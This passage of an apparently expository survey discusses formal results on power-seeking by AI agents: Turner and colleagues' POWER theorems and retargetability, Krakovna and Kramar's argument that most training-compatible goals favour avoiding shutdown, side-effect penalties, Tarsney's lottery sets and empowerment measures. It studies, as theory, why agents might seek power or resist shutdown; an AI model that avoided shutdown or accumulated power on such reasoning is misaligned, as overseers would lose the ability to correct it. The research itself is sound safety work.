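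The theorem also describes where agents tend to end up but not which moves they make to get there, and keeping more options open can be a detour. Turner and colleagues give an example in which going north leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and going north-east leads to one with POWER 2/3. Going north-east is still optimal with probability 2/3 when rewards are independent and uniform and γ is 1. In the AXRP interview, Turner explained the idea with a person who can teleport to every place on Earth but one. Using a step to upgrade the teleporter would add the last place, but for most goals it is better to go straight to the destination.

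POWER also assumes that the agent can find the best policy for any goal. This implies that anyone who can buy a lottery ticket has the power to win, because some policy picks the winning number. The paper therefore defines a second version of POWER that uses only the policies an agent actually knows. One example has five terminal states, two of which are each behind a single action hidden among an astronomical number of others. With rewards drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 and γ at 1, an agent that knows nothing about the environment and acts at random scores 1/2. An agent that can find the three easy states scores 3/4, the average of the largest of three draws, and one that can find all five scores 5/6. Two of the easy states lie in one direction, and the third lies in the other with both hidden states, so the direction that offers more power depends on what the agent knows.

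### Agents that don't optimize

Real systems rarely follow optimal policies. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) show that the counting argument can apply without optimality if someone could redirect the system's decision-making procedure by changing an input, such as a utility function.

Let A and B be two sets of outcomes. A decision rule is n-retargetable from A to B if, for every input that makes it favour A, n relabellings each produce an input that makes it favour B. The new inputs must be allowed, and no two may be the same. Then, among the relabelled versions of any input, at least n times as many make the rule favour B as make it favour A. The 2021 theorems are the case where n is 1 and the rule is to follow an optimal policy.

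Their simplest illustration comes from the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can end up with either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, which gives six variants. The paper's figures for four decision rules come to:

| Decision rule | Variants favouring fruit | Variants favouring the ghost | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
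| Pick the best outcome | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Pick the worst outcome | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Pick better outcomes with exponentially higher probability | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Pick at random among outcomes worth at least 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

Even an agent that tries to do as badly as possible usually survives, because two of the three possible worst outcomes are fruit. The last rule is a form of satisficing, which means accepting any outcome that is good enough. It has the same formal tendency as the other rules, but in four of the six variants death is as likely as fruit.

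Turner and Tadepalli prove the general result for any rule whose choice depends only on the expected utilities of the available lotteries. The theorem requires that B contain n copies of A, and that each relabelling involved leave the full set of available lotteries unchanged. Because it requires copies, the difficulty that chance creates applies here too. The theorem doesn't apply to a rule that picks the ghost regardless of its input, because such a rule is not retargetable.

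The prediction also depends on what the relabelling swaps. Turner and Tadepalli discuss Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player has five possible first actions. A rule that picks whichever first action has the highest reward is 4-retargetable away from "down", so for most inputs it picks something else. But if every first action except "down" kills the player, then "down" is the best first action for most rewards over states, because it leads to many more outcomes. The predictions for this game are therefore opposite, depending on whether the agent's goal ranks actions or their outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over actions less worrying, but also less useful in practice.

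Their longer example is about whether an agent leaves the first room of the game. A player who leaves can reach far more screens after 1,000 steps than one who stays. If the agent chooses the reachable final screen with the highest reward, n is the number of screens that require leaving divided by the number that don't, rounded down. Choosing a final screen at random also takes the agent out of the room in most cases. This differs from pressing buttons at random, as driving to a random address differs from turning the steering wheel at random.

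All of this assumes that the agent can carry out what it chooses. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, never learned to leave the first room, so changing the reward could not redirect it to the others. Suppose instead that an algorithm can explore three more rooms, which contain a sword, and that the first room contains only a key. If both items have positive reward and the key is worth more, the agent may take the key and stay. Swapping the two rewards makes it leave to get the sword. Turner and Tadepalli speculate from such cases that better algorithms will be more retargetable and so will show stronger tendencies to seek power. The examples support the claim about retargetability more than the claim about power-seeking. They show that an agent needs competence before a change of reward can redirect it, but whether most redirections lead to power depends on whether the environment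 contains the right copies.

### Goals that fit the training data

Developers reward behaviour they want, so training doesn't pick goals at random from all possible goals. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, ask how much of the counting argument still holds when goals are selected this way. They assume that training gives the agent a goal, which they model as a reward function that may differ from the one used in training. The candidates are all the reward functions under which the trained agent's behaviour in the training states was optimal, which they call the training-compatible goal set.

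In the game CoinRun, the coin was at the end of the level throughout training. The set of goals consistent with training therefore includes goals that reward reaching the coin and goals that reward reaching the end. When the coin was somewhere else in testing, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new situation where one action is certain to shut it down. They compare shutdown with recurrent states, which the agent can keep returning to. In their model, the agent receives the reward for shutdown once, but it receives the reward for a recurrent state on every visit. In the 2021 model, the agent instead stays in the terminal state and collects its reward forever.

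If shutdown is the best choice under some goal, its reward must be higher than that of any recurrent state the agent could visit often enough. If we swap the rewards of shutdown and one such state, the agent can get the higher reward many times by staying on but the lower one only once by shutting down, so it avoids shutdown. Each such state gives a different swap, so if there are n such states, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals in the set lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

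A recurrent state qualifies if the agent's expected discounted visits to it total more than one. For a state that the agent can reach in three steps and then stay in, the visits total γ² + γ³ + … = γ²/(1 − γ), which is more than 1 when γ is above about 0.62. With nine qualifying states, at least 90% of training-compatible goals would favour avoiding shutdown.

The result depends on six assumptions, which Krakovna and Kramar list:

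- The agent learns a goal during training.
- Training picks that goal uniformly at random from the compatible set.
- The numbers of states and actions are finite.
- No state has a negative reward.
- The discount rate is high enough.
- The agent can't get from the new situation back to any state it visited in training.

The second assumption turns a count of goals into a probability. If training favours some compatible goals over others, the true probability could be higher or lower than n/(n + 1). The fourth matters because an agent that lost something at every step could do better by shutting down.

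The swap also has to leave the agent's training behaviour optimal. This is easy to guarantee if the agent had no way to reach the new states during training. If it could have reached them but never did, moving a large reward to one of them might make its old behaviour suboptimal, in which case the new goal would no longer belong to the compatible set.

### Reward functions and goals

In their 2021 conference abstract, Turner and colleagues described the worry as agents seeking power "in pursuit of the objectives we specify for them". In the revised version, they wrote "their objectives" instead. The change reflects a distinction Turner came to stress between the reward function used to train an agent and the goal, if any, that the agent ends up with.

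In his doctoral thesis, Turner (2022) still concluded from the theorems that most agent goals conflict with ours, so an agent would very probably resist correction. In a footnote to their paper that same year, Turner and Tadepalli cautioned that they used "reward function" somewhat loosely. They summarized Turner's argument that capable reinforcement learning algorithms don't necessarily produce networks that are best understood as trying to get reward. In many of these algorithms, reward determines how training adjusts the network. This shapes how the network behaves in new situations, but doesn't ensure that it will pursue high reward in them.

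This doesn't affect the mathematics, since a theorem about which policies are optimal for a reward function is true whether or not any system follows them. But it means we can't predict how trained agents will behave directly from the theorems. Even if most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open, it doesn't follow that most would train an agent to do so. Turner had already said on the AXRP podcast that the 2021 paper alone should not significantly change people's views of real-world risk, because it assumes optimal policies and an agent that can observe the whole state.

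Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent has a goal, which may differ from the training reward. Turner and Tadepalli's framework can instead treat the whole training process as the decision rule, with the reward function as its input. The argument then depends on whether permuting the reward function would redirect the trained agent to correspondingly different results, not on whether the agent wants reward. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that it would, because different rewards would instil different internal goals, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would presumably change their priorities.

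## Comparing sets of reachable states and lotteries

One can compare positions by the set of results an agent can bring about from each, which is simpler than comparing visit distributions. Economists treat menus in much the same way. In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, Pattanaik and Xu (1990) showed that anyone who accepts three plausible axioms must rank menus by the number of options on them. For an agent, that would mean counting the states it can reach.

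A state counts as reachable even if the agent can get there only by luck. The live and dead panels have the same reachable set, places A and B, although only the live panel lets the agent choose between them. Counting reachable states can even favour the position with less control. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) compares a choice between two certain outcomes with a choice between two coin tosses. If the tosses have four different results between them, the reachable sets have two and four members. Adding up the best chance of getting each result gives 2 in both cases. Squaring the chances before adding them gives 2 for the certain outcomes and 1 for the coin tosses, which favours the certain outcomes. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) makes this preference for reliability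 an axiom.

### Discounted reachability

A cut-off, such as counting only states the agent can reach with 90% probability, would treat a chance of 89% as no chance at all. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, instead give each state a score. The reachability of state y from state x is

R(x; y) = max over policies of E[γᴺ],

where N is the number of steps the policy takes to get from x to y, and γ is a discount rate. Runs that never arrive count as zero. Suppose γ is 0.9. A state that the agent can reach for certain in one step scores 0.9. If getting there depends on a single coin toss, it scores 0.45, and if the agent can toss again at every step until it succeeds, about 0.82. With γ at 1, the score is the best chance of ever arriving, which is 1, 1/2 and 1 in these three cases.

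Krakovna and colleagues wanted an agent carrying a box across a room to avoid breaking vases, without anyone having to list everything it shouldn't break. At each step their agent receives

r − β·d,

where r is the task reward, β sets the weight of the penalty, and d measures how far the agent has moved the world from a baseline. Their preferred baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing at its last step, so it pays for each change only once.

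The simplest choice of d is unreachability, which is 1 minus the reachability of the baseline from the current state. With γ at 1, any change that the agent can never reverse then scores the maximum of 1, whether it breaks one vase or a hundred. Relative reachability fixes this by averaging the losses over all states:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0),

where s is the current state, s′ is the baseline, |S| is the number of states and the sum runs over every state y.

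Suppose a room holds two vases that the agent can break but not mend, and a state records only which vases are intact. With γ at 1 and the untouched room as the baseline, the scores are:

| Vases broken | States still reachable | Unreachability | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 of 4 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 2 of 4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Both | 1 of 4 | 1 | 3/4 |

With β at 10, the relative reachability penalty is 5 points for breaking one vase and 7.5 for breaking both. The unreachability penalty is 10 points in both cases, so an agent that was going to break one vase anyway would have no reason to spare the other.

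The improvement shrinks as the damage grows. Each broken vase halves the number of reachable states, so breaking k vases scores 1 − 2⁻ᵏ. In a room of 100 vases, breaking one scores 0.5, ten scores 0.999, and all 100 scores just under 1. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states people care about. This would help, but someone would have to supply the weights.

They also tested the measures on a learning agent that had to push a box aside to reach its goal. The shortest route left the box stuck in a corner, while a slightly longer one left it movable. The agent couldn't exactly undo either push, because it ended up on the far side of the box. It took the short route under the unreachability penalty, whatever the baseline, and nearly always took the longer one under relative reachability.

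Relative reachability depends on which states the agent loses, whereas empowerment depends only on how many states it can tell apart and how reliably it can reach them. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent that replaces a dish of sushi with a vase. The agent's empowerment might not change, because it has gained as many options as it lost, but relative reachability still counts the loss of every state that contains the sushi.

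### From states to goals

Scoring states one at a time can miss a loss of control. Suppose there are three outcomes, A, B and C. A "veto" position lets the agent rule out one of them, leaving the other two equally likely. A "boost" position lets it raise one outcome to a chance of 1/2, leaving 1/4 for each of the others. In both positions, the agent can give any single outcome a chance of at most 1/2, so it loses no reachability by moving from veto to boost. But if it wants only to avoid C, its chance of success falls from 1 to 3/4.

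We can detect this loss by tracking goals instead of states. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, do so with a method they call attainable utility preservation. The designer gives the agent its main reward function R and a set of auxiliary ones. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most the agent could get under auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. The agent's reward is

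R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅),

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose two auxiliary goals are worth 4 and 6 if the agent waits, but 2 and 7 if it acts. The changes add up to 3 and the values of waiting to 10, so with λ at 0.67 the agent loses about 0.2 of its reward for acting. Gains count as well as losses, because otherwise the agent could escape shutdown without a penalty.

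Relative reachability is close to a special case, with one auxiliary goal for reaching each state and no penalty for gains. The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble what the designer wants. In small grid worlds, five randomly generated reward functions were enough to make the agent avoid side effects that none of them specified. Turner and his co-authors take this as evidence that the values an agent can attain for different goals tend to rise and fall together. An argument from open options also depends on this correlation, although results in a grid world are weak evidence about larger environments.

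### Tarsney's lottery sets

Tarsney avoids choosing a list of goals by comparing everything an agent could bring about. His agent moves through a finite decision tree with at least three possible final outcomes. It follows a policy, which Tarsney calls a strategy and which may randomize. Each strategy available from a position produces a lottery over final outcomes, and the position's lottery set contains all of these lotteries. The agent maximizes expected utility, so a position is worth as much to it as the best lottery in the set. Only final outcomes have utilities, so unlike Turner and colleagues' model of POWER, Tarsney's model doesn't require rewards that add up over time.

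Tarsney then asks what a "random agent" would choose, given three conditions on how its utility function is generated:

- Swapping utilities between outcomes never changes how likely a utility function is.
- Every region of possible utility functions with positive volume has some chance.
- The chance that the agent values all outcomes equally is zero.

A ranking of positions is weakly convergent if, for any two positions, a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked one as the lower. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher-ranked one, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1. Each claim must hold for every distribution that meets the three conditions.

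Tarsney defines four ways in which position X can offer more power than position Y:

| Relation | When X offers more power than Y | Strongest convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | X offers every lottery that Y does, and at least one more | Strict |
| Interiority | Y's lotteries all lie strictly inside X's set | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | The condition for inclusion holds once some outcomes in Y's lotteries trade places | Weak |
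| Permuted interiority | The condition for interiority holds once some outcomes in Y's lotteries trade places | Strict |

Veto ranks above boost by inclusion. The boost lottery that favours A is an even mix of ruling out B and ruling out C, so an agent in the veto position can produce it by tossing a coin to decide which to rule out. No agent can do worse with the larger set. In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, Kreps (1979) showed that people who rate a menu at least as highly as any part of it choose as if unsure of their own future tastes. In Tarsney's model, the uncertainty belongs to whoever is trying to predict the agent.

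To show that inclusion is strictly convergent, Tarsney must show that some random agents do better with the larger set. Because agents can randomize, any mix of two available lotteries is also available, so the set of lotteries is convex. For any lottery outside such a set, some utility function values it above everything inside. Small changes to that function preserve the ranking, so a whole region of utility functions shares it, and the second condition gives that region a positive probability. Convergence isn't absolute, because many agents may be indifferent between the two sets. If X offers a choice between A and B while Y offers only A, everyone who prefers A to B does equally well with X or Y.

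These ties disappear when Y's best lottery lies strictly inside X's set, because X then also offers a slightly better lottery, with a little probability moved from a worse outcome to a better one. This holds for every agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes. The panel example, with only two outcomes, fits the same pattern, because the dead panel's even chance lies strictly between the extremes available on the live panel.

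### When a larger set is no more likely to win

Inclusion and interiority can't compare a position that offers apples with one that offers cherries and pears. Permuted inclusion can, much like Turner and colleagues' test of whether one set contains a copy of another. Permuted inclusion is weakly convergent because a random agent is as likely to favour a set as any permuted version of it, and additional lotteries never make a set worse.

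Tarsney's counterexample to strict convergence uses three lotteries:

| Choice | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Down, then first option | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Down, then second option | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

Going up leads to one lottery, while going down offers a choice between a copy of that lottery with A and B swapped and an additional lottery. Yet a random agent is equally likely to go either way. All three lotteries give C the same chance, so the agent's choice depends only on whether it prefers A or B. An agent that prefers A goes up, and one that prefers B goes down and takes the additional lottery. The additional lottery helps only agents that would have gone down even without it.

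The second option does help agents that prefer B, though. If a and b are the values of A and B, going down is better than going up by (b − a)/3 when B is better, compared with (b − a)/6 without the second option. When A is better, going up is better by only (a − b)/6. A measure such as POWER, which averages best attainable values, would therefore rank going down higher, even though agents are no more likely to choose it.

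Permuted interiority restores strict convergence. A random agent is equally likely to prefer Y or its permuted copy. Agents that prefer the copy choose X, because X contains it. Some agents slightly prefer Y to the copy, but the extra options around the copy make X better than Y for them too. A random agent is therefore more likely to choose X than Y.

The choice still isn't certain. Tarsney's example of this doesn't meet his own definition, because it puts a lottery on a line segment, which has no interior in a space of four outcomes. In an example that does, Y gives A an 80% chance and B and C 10% each. X offers B for certain, a 60% chance of B and 40% of A, or a 60% chance of B and 40% of C. If we swap A and B, Y's lottery lies strictly inside X's set. But an agent that cares only about A prefers Y, since X gives A at most a 40% chance.

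### Why no complete ranking works

All four relations leave many pairs of positions unranked. Tarsney proves that no ranking that covers every pair can be even weakly convergent. A small change to the boost position shows why. The agent can now raise the probability of one outcome to 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the others, while the veto position stays the same.

An agent that is easy to please, with two outcomes worth 1 and one worth 0, gets 1 from the veto position by ruling out the bad outcome, but only 4/5 from the boost position. An agent that is hard to please, with one outcome worth 1 and two worth 0, gets 1/2 from the veto and 3/5 from the boost. Tarsney's proof covers any number n of outcomes from three upwards. The veto gives each remaining outcome a probability of 1/(n − 1), while the boost gives the favoured outcome 3/(n + 2) and every other outcome 1/(n + 2). With these probabilities,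 the two kinds of agent disagree about which position is better for every such n.

Suppose 99% of random agents are easy to please, with every outcome equally likely to be the bad one, and the other 1% are spread evenly over all utility functions. This distribution meets Tarsney's three conditions, and nearly all agents choose the veto. If 99% are hard to please instead, nearly all choose the boost. A complete ranking must put the veto above, below or level with the boost, and each is wrong for at least one of the two distributions.

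Knowing the distribution settles this case. If the three values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the veto is better whenever the middle value is more than a third of the way from the lowest to the highest, which happens with probability 2/3.

Any numerical measure of power produces a complete ranking, so it can't be convergent in Tarsney's sense. Tarsney considers averaging the agent's best chance of bringing about each event, where an event is any set of outcomes. Heitzig and Potham's measure is the base-2 logarithm of the sum of squared chances over a chosen set of goals, and their conditions allow a goal to be one outcome or several. For someone who always makes the best choice, the figures are:

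| Measure | Veto | Boost |
|---|---|---|
| Tarsney's average over all eight events | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Heitzig and Potham, one goal for each outcome | −0.42 bits | 0.11 bits |
| Heitzig and Potham, one goal for each non-empty event | 2.25 bits | 2 bits |

The last two rows use the same formula but give opposite rankings. The boost ranks higher when each goal requires one particular outcome, but the veto ranks higher when goals that only require avoiding a particular outcome are added. This matters less for Heitzig and Potham's purpose of giving AI systems the objective of preserving people's power, because a designer can decide which human goals to include. Someone predicting an unknown agent's behaviour does not have that choice.

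### Near-absolute power

Agents disagree less as one position approaches absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power can choose any possible lottery, so no agent, whether easy or hard to please, can do better in another position.

Suppose a strong position lets the agent give any one of the three outcomes a 90% chance, leaving 5% for each of the others. None of the four relations ranks it against the veto position, because only the veto can reduce an outcome's chance to zero. The easy-to-please agent still prefers the veto position, by 1 to 0.95, but the hard-to-please agent prefers the strong position, by 0.9 to 0.5. If an agent's values for the outcomes are independent and uniform, it chooses the strong position with probability 8/9. If the strong position can give any outcome a 99% chance, with the rest split evenly, that probability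 rises to 98/99.

The exceptions also have little at stake. If utilities lie between 0 and 1 and an agent can give any outcome a chance of at least 1 − ε, no alternative can be better by more than ε, whatever the distribution of goals. Tarsney concludes that near-absolute power would tempt most expected utility maximizers unless their prospects without it were already very good or they had to sacrifice a great deal to get it. He expects the results to predict much less in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people can't hope for anything close to absolute power, and pursuing power is risky and can mean giving up a quiet private life.

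### Is the result trivial?

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, warns that some definitions of power guarantee that it is useful. If power means being able to pursue your ends effectively at no cost, it is useful, but so are free birthday candles, and nobody concludes that superintelligent machines will collect candles. Thorstad makes a similar complaint about POWER. Agents unsurprisingly want to be better placed to achieve their goals, which might be to help humanity or save the whales.

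Tarsney grants that his first two results are elementary, and notes that his relations, unlike Gallow's definition, don't depend on an agent's particular ends. He also argues that the results cover more specific goals, including survival, information and all-purpose resources, and that they have implications for the risks agents will take. Suppose an agent can have Y for certain, or can gamble on X with a probability p of getting an outcome worth 0 instead. It gambles if (1 − p) times the value of X exceeds the value of Y. If X ranks above Y by interiority, every agent with real preferences will accept the gamble when p is small enough. If X ranks above Y only by inclusion, some agents will accept it when p is small enough.

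Whether a resource counts as power can depend on the relation used to compare sets. A free box of candles makes a few more lotteries available, so it counts as power by inclusion, but it fails the interiority test because candles don't help with most other outcomes. Money or energy might come closer to passing, although Tarsney admits that treating them as useful for every possible end is an idealization.

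Gallow also points out that a longer menu takes more time to consider and can make other people resentful. Tarsney's model can include the delay and resentment in the outcomes. But then the longer menu no longer offers the shorter menu's results without delay or resentment, so inclusion doesn't apply. Tarsney accepts that real choices nearly always involve such trade-offs, and that inclusion and interiority will therefore rarely rank them.

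Willingness to take risks also varies widely between goals. The hard-to-please agent would accept up to a 44% risk of the worst outcome to gamble on the 90% position instead of taking a guaranteed veto, while the easy-to-please agent would accept no risk. Gallow makes the same point about wealth. Being a billionaire might well help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money.

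## What changes when the agent can react to chance

Visit distributions and lottery sets both assume that an agent can respond to events as they happen, whereas the original form of empowerment covers only fixed action sequences. When outcomes depend on chance, the two approaches can rank the same positions in opposite orders.

### A grid with traps

Gregor and colleagues built a small grid world to show this. A narrow corridor at the top left leads to an open square with cells coloured like a chessboard. On one colour, the agent can safely move only left or right, and on the other, only up or down. Any other action, including choosing to stay put, sends it to the top-left corner, where it has only a small chance of escaping at each step. Safe actions sometimes fail to move the agent.

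An agent that can see where it is can therefore cross the square without being trapped, whereas a blind agent soon loses track of which colour it is standing on. Suppose a correct action moves the agent 80% of the time, and a blind agent alternates horizontal and vertical moves. Each action after the first is safe only if all the earlier ones worked, so the chance of getting through n actions without a reset is 0.8ⁿ⁻¹, which is 80% for two actions and 33% for six.

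Gregor and colleagues calculated exact open-loop empowerment for sequences of one to six actions. It was low in the square and fell as the sequences got longer, because longer sequences more often end in the same corner whatever actions they contain. It was highest in the corridor, so an agent maximizing this measure would go there and stay.

Closed-loop empowerment grows with the number of steps and is higher near the centre of the square. Gregor and colleagues describe the growth as quadratic, which must refer to the number of cells the agent can reliably reach, since empowerment is a logarithm. If the agent makes an even number n of successful moves, half are horizontal and half are vertical. It can end in any of n/2 + 1 columns and n/2 + 1 rows, which gives (n/2 + 1)² cells. That is 4 cells after two moves, 9 after four and 16 after six. Failed moves slow the agent down but don't trap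 it. The paper gives no table of closed-loop values for this grid, but its learning agent found ways to reach different parts of the square.

The traps make this an extreme case. In another experiment, the only hazard was that the environment pushed the agent in a random direction after each step. Gregor and colleagues trained agents that could see where they were along the way and agents that couldn't, then converted their empowerment into an approximate number of reachable states:

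| Grid | Steps | Open loop | Closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, size 10 | 10 | 3.7 | 12.6 |
| Open, size 10 | 20 | 4.1 | 15.1 |
| Four rooms, size 15 | 15 | 3.3 | 19.0 |
| Four rooms, size 25 | 25 | 4.7 | 45.9 |

These are learned estimates, so part of each gap may reflect how well the training worked. With feedback, the agent also regained only some of the control it lost to noise. In the largest grid, an agent without noise could reach about 403 states in the same number of steps.

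### Directed information

Extending empowerment to agents that react is a problem because their actions depend on their observations, so the two can be correlated even if the agent controls nothing. For example, suppose a screen shows the result of a new coin toss at every step, and an agent's second action copies the first result. The mutual information between the agent's first two actions and the first two results is one bit, even though the agent has no effect on the coin.

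In 1990, the information theorist James Massey proposed a quantity that leaves out this kind of correlation. The directed information from n actions to n observations is

I(Aⁿ → Oⁿ) = Σ I(Aⁱ; Oᵢ | Oⁱ⁻¹), summed over i = 1, 2, …, n,

where Aⁱ is the first i actions, Oᵢ is the observation that follows them and Oⁱ⁻¹ is all the earlier observations. Each term measures how much the actions so far reveal about the next observation, beyond what earlier observations already revealed. For the copying agent, every term is zero. Massey and a co-author later proved that the mutual information between two sequences is the sum of the directed information in each direction. The copying agent's one bit runs entirely from the coin to the agent.

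*Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours* (Capdepuy, 2010) uses this quantity to define empowerment for agents that react. Closed-loop empowerment is the most directed information from actions to observations that any policy can achieve, including policies that randomize or remember everything that has happened. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) generalizes the definition to any stretch of actions and any stretch of observations, so it can measure, for example, how much an agent's first three actions influence its tenth observation.

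Closed-loop empowerment is never lower than the open-loop figure. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, who study how much power a machine leaves to a person, give a short argument for this:

- A fixed sequence is a policy that ignores what the agent observes, so the closed-loop maximum covers every open-loop choice and more.
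- When actions ignore observations, no information runs from observations to actions, so directed information equals mutual information.
- The final state is part of the full record of states, and the full record can't reveal less about the actions than its last entry does.

The new definition lets the agent react, and it also records everything the agent observes, whereas the original measure records only the final state. Recording more can raise the figure even when the agent doesn't react to anything. For example, if an agent chooses between two corridors that lead to the same room, the full record contains one bit of information about its choice, while the final state contains none. Similarly, an agent that chose a button blind at the live panel would score one bit if the record included the coin.

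This also affects Abel and colleagues' result that their definition reduces to the original one for agents that fix their actions in advance. Their formula for the original measure uses only the last observation, but their proof uses all of them. The formula and the proof agree only when the last observation gives as much information about the actions as the whole record does. To isolate the effect of feedback, both measures have to use the same part of the record, as they do in Gregor and colleagues' grids, where both measure information about the final state.

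### POWER and empowerment compared

The same distinction helps with three small environments that Turner and colleagues use to argue that POWER captures control better than empowerment does. All three can be simplified to versions without any randomness.

Empowerment can depend on whether the number of steps is odd or even. Suppose a hall opens onto two rooms, and each room leads only back to the hall. An agent that starts in the hall can be in either room after an odd number of steps, so its empowerment is one bit, but after an even number it is always back in the hall, so its empowerment is zero. Empowerment therefore doesn't converge as the horizon grows. POWER converges as γ approaches 1, because it counts every visit and discounts later ones gradually. If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the hall's POWER approaches 7/12.

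In the other two environments, the agent passes through an intermediate state on its way to a final one. Suppose there are two intermediate states and two final states. In the rigid version, each intermediate state leads to a different final state, while in the flexible version, each can lead to either. Empowerment is one bit in both versions, whether the agent looks one step ahead or two. But an agent that values the first intermediate state and the second final state can visit both only in the flexible version. If the values of the four states are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the highest total value the agent can collect averages about 1.33 in the flexible version and 1.23 in the rigid one.

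Letting the agent react wouldn't solve either problem:

| Environment | Fault in the empowerment figure | Source of the fault | Fixed by allowing reactions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall with two rooms | Switches between one bit and zero | A fixed horizon, with only the last state recorded | No |
| Rigid and flexible routes | Equal for both | Only the last state recorded | No |
| Grid with traps | Falls as the horizon grows | Actions fixed in advance | Yes |

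Turner and colleagues suggest that empowerment could instead measure the information between actions and the whole sequence of states that stationary policies produce. The hall would then score one bit at every horizon, the rigid routes one bit, and the flexible routes two. They still prefer POWER for Markov decision processes because it is based on the value an agent can attain. POWER also automatically accounts for the agent's reactions to chance, because it uses policies instead of fixed action sequences.

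However, POWER can also fail to separate positions when the agent looks far ahead. Turner and colleagues prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and an agent can move with certainty between two states in one step, in either direction, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ. With γ at 0.99, stepping from a dead end to a crossroads would therefore raise POWER by at most 0.01.

### The value of information

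Reacting to chance is useful only if the agent learns something that would change its choice. The statistician I. J. Good proved in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967) that an expected utility maximizer never expects to do worse by looking at free information before it acts. If y is what the agent might observe and u is its utility, then

E[max over a of E(u | a, y)] ≥ max over a of E(u | a),

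where a runs over the available actions. The proof takes two steps. Whatever the agent observes, it can still take the action that would have been best without looking, so its best choice after each observation is at least as good as that action. Averaging over the possible observations preserves the inequality. The two sides are equal only if some single action is best whatever the agent observes.

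In terms of Tarsney's lottery sets, an agent that observes chance outcomes keeps every lottery it had, because it can ignore what it sees, and it may gain new ones. But the list of action sequences is the same whether or not the agent will learn anything, so an open-loop count assigns no value to the information.

Good's theorem assumes that looking uses no resources and has no effect except to inform the agent, and that the agent will choose well afterwards. Someone who wanted to enjoy a surprise could do better by not looking, because looking would change the outcome they cared about.

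Economists found a related effect in irreversible decisions. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Arrow and Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area when its future value is uncertain. They concluded that preservation has an extra value, which they called quasi-option value, even if the planner has no aversion to risk. This is because development can't be undone, and a planner who waits can still develop the area after learning more. The same year, Henry showed in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* that planners who replace uncertain benefits with their averages will choose irreversible options too often.

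For example, suppose a planner can dam a valley now or decide next year. Building now brings in 1 this year and 6 next year. Leaving the valley alone brings in nothing this year. Next year, a new dam would bring in 6, while the untouched valley would be worth either 10 or 0, with equal probability. A free survey, finished before next year's decision, would reveal which. The best totals are:

| Decision this year | Without the survey | With the survey |
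|---|---|---|
| Build now | 7 | 7 |
| Wait | 6 | 8 |

Without the survey, a planner who waited would build next year, because building then is worth 6 and the valley is worth 5 on average. With the survey, the planner keeps the valley if it is worth 10 and builds if it is worth 0, for an average of 8. The survey therefore changes the best decision this year, before anyone knows its result.

Arrow and Fisher, like Henry, compared a planner who learns with one who treats the average as certain. In this example, treating the average as certain gives the same answers as having no survey, but it may not when benefits aren't proportional to the uncertain quantity. Hanemann's *Information and the Concept of Option Value* (1989) compares planning with learning (closed-loop) and without it (open-loop), keeping the uncertainty the same in both cases. Quasi-option value is how much learning improves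 waiting relative to building, which here is (8 − 7) − (6 − 7) = 2.

Because the survey is useless once the dam is built, this equals the value of the information to a planner who has already decided to wait. The survey is worth only 1 to a planner who hasn't decided, since it raises the best total from 7 to 8. A planner who ignored the survey but added 2 points to the total for waiting would still make the right decision.

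The agent has three action sequences with or without the survey: build now, wait and then build, or wait and then keep the valley. The survey adds two contingency plans, one that keeps the valley only if it is valuable and one that keeps it only if it is worthless. The first of these plans accounts for the whole gain.

In this kind of decision, quasi-option value is never negative, whatever the planner's goal, so it is a good reason to expect agents with many different goals to see some value in keeping options open. But they may not keep them open. If building now brought in 3 this year instead of 1, it would be worth 9 in total, more than waiting, even with the survey. The argument also assumes that the information arrives if the agent waits. If the planner could learn the valley's value only by building a small trial dam, the value of information would be a reason to start building.

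### Is replanning enough?

One reason to keep using open-loop measures is their lower computing cost, and Salge and colleagues note that the theory behind them is also better developed. But computing the closed-loop form doesn't require listing every policy. *A Unified Bellman Equation for Causal Information and Value* (2017) derives a recursion for directed information that breaks the calculation into single steps. For an agent that sees the full state, such a recursion can be written

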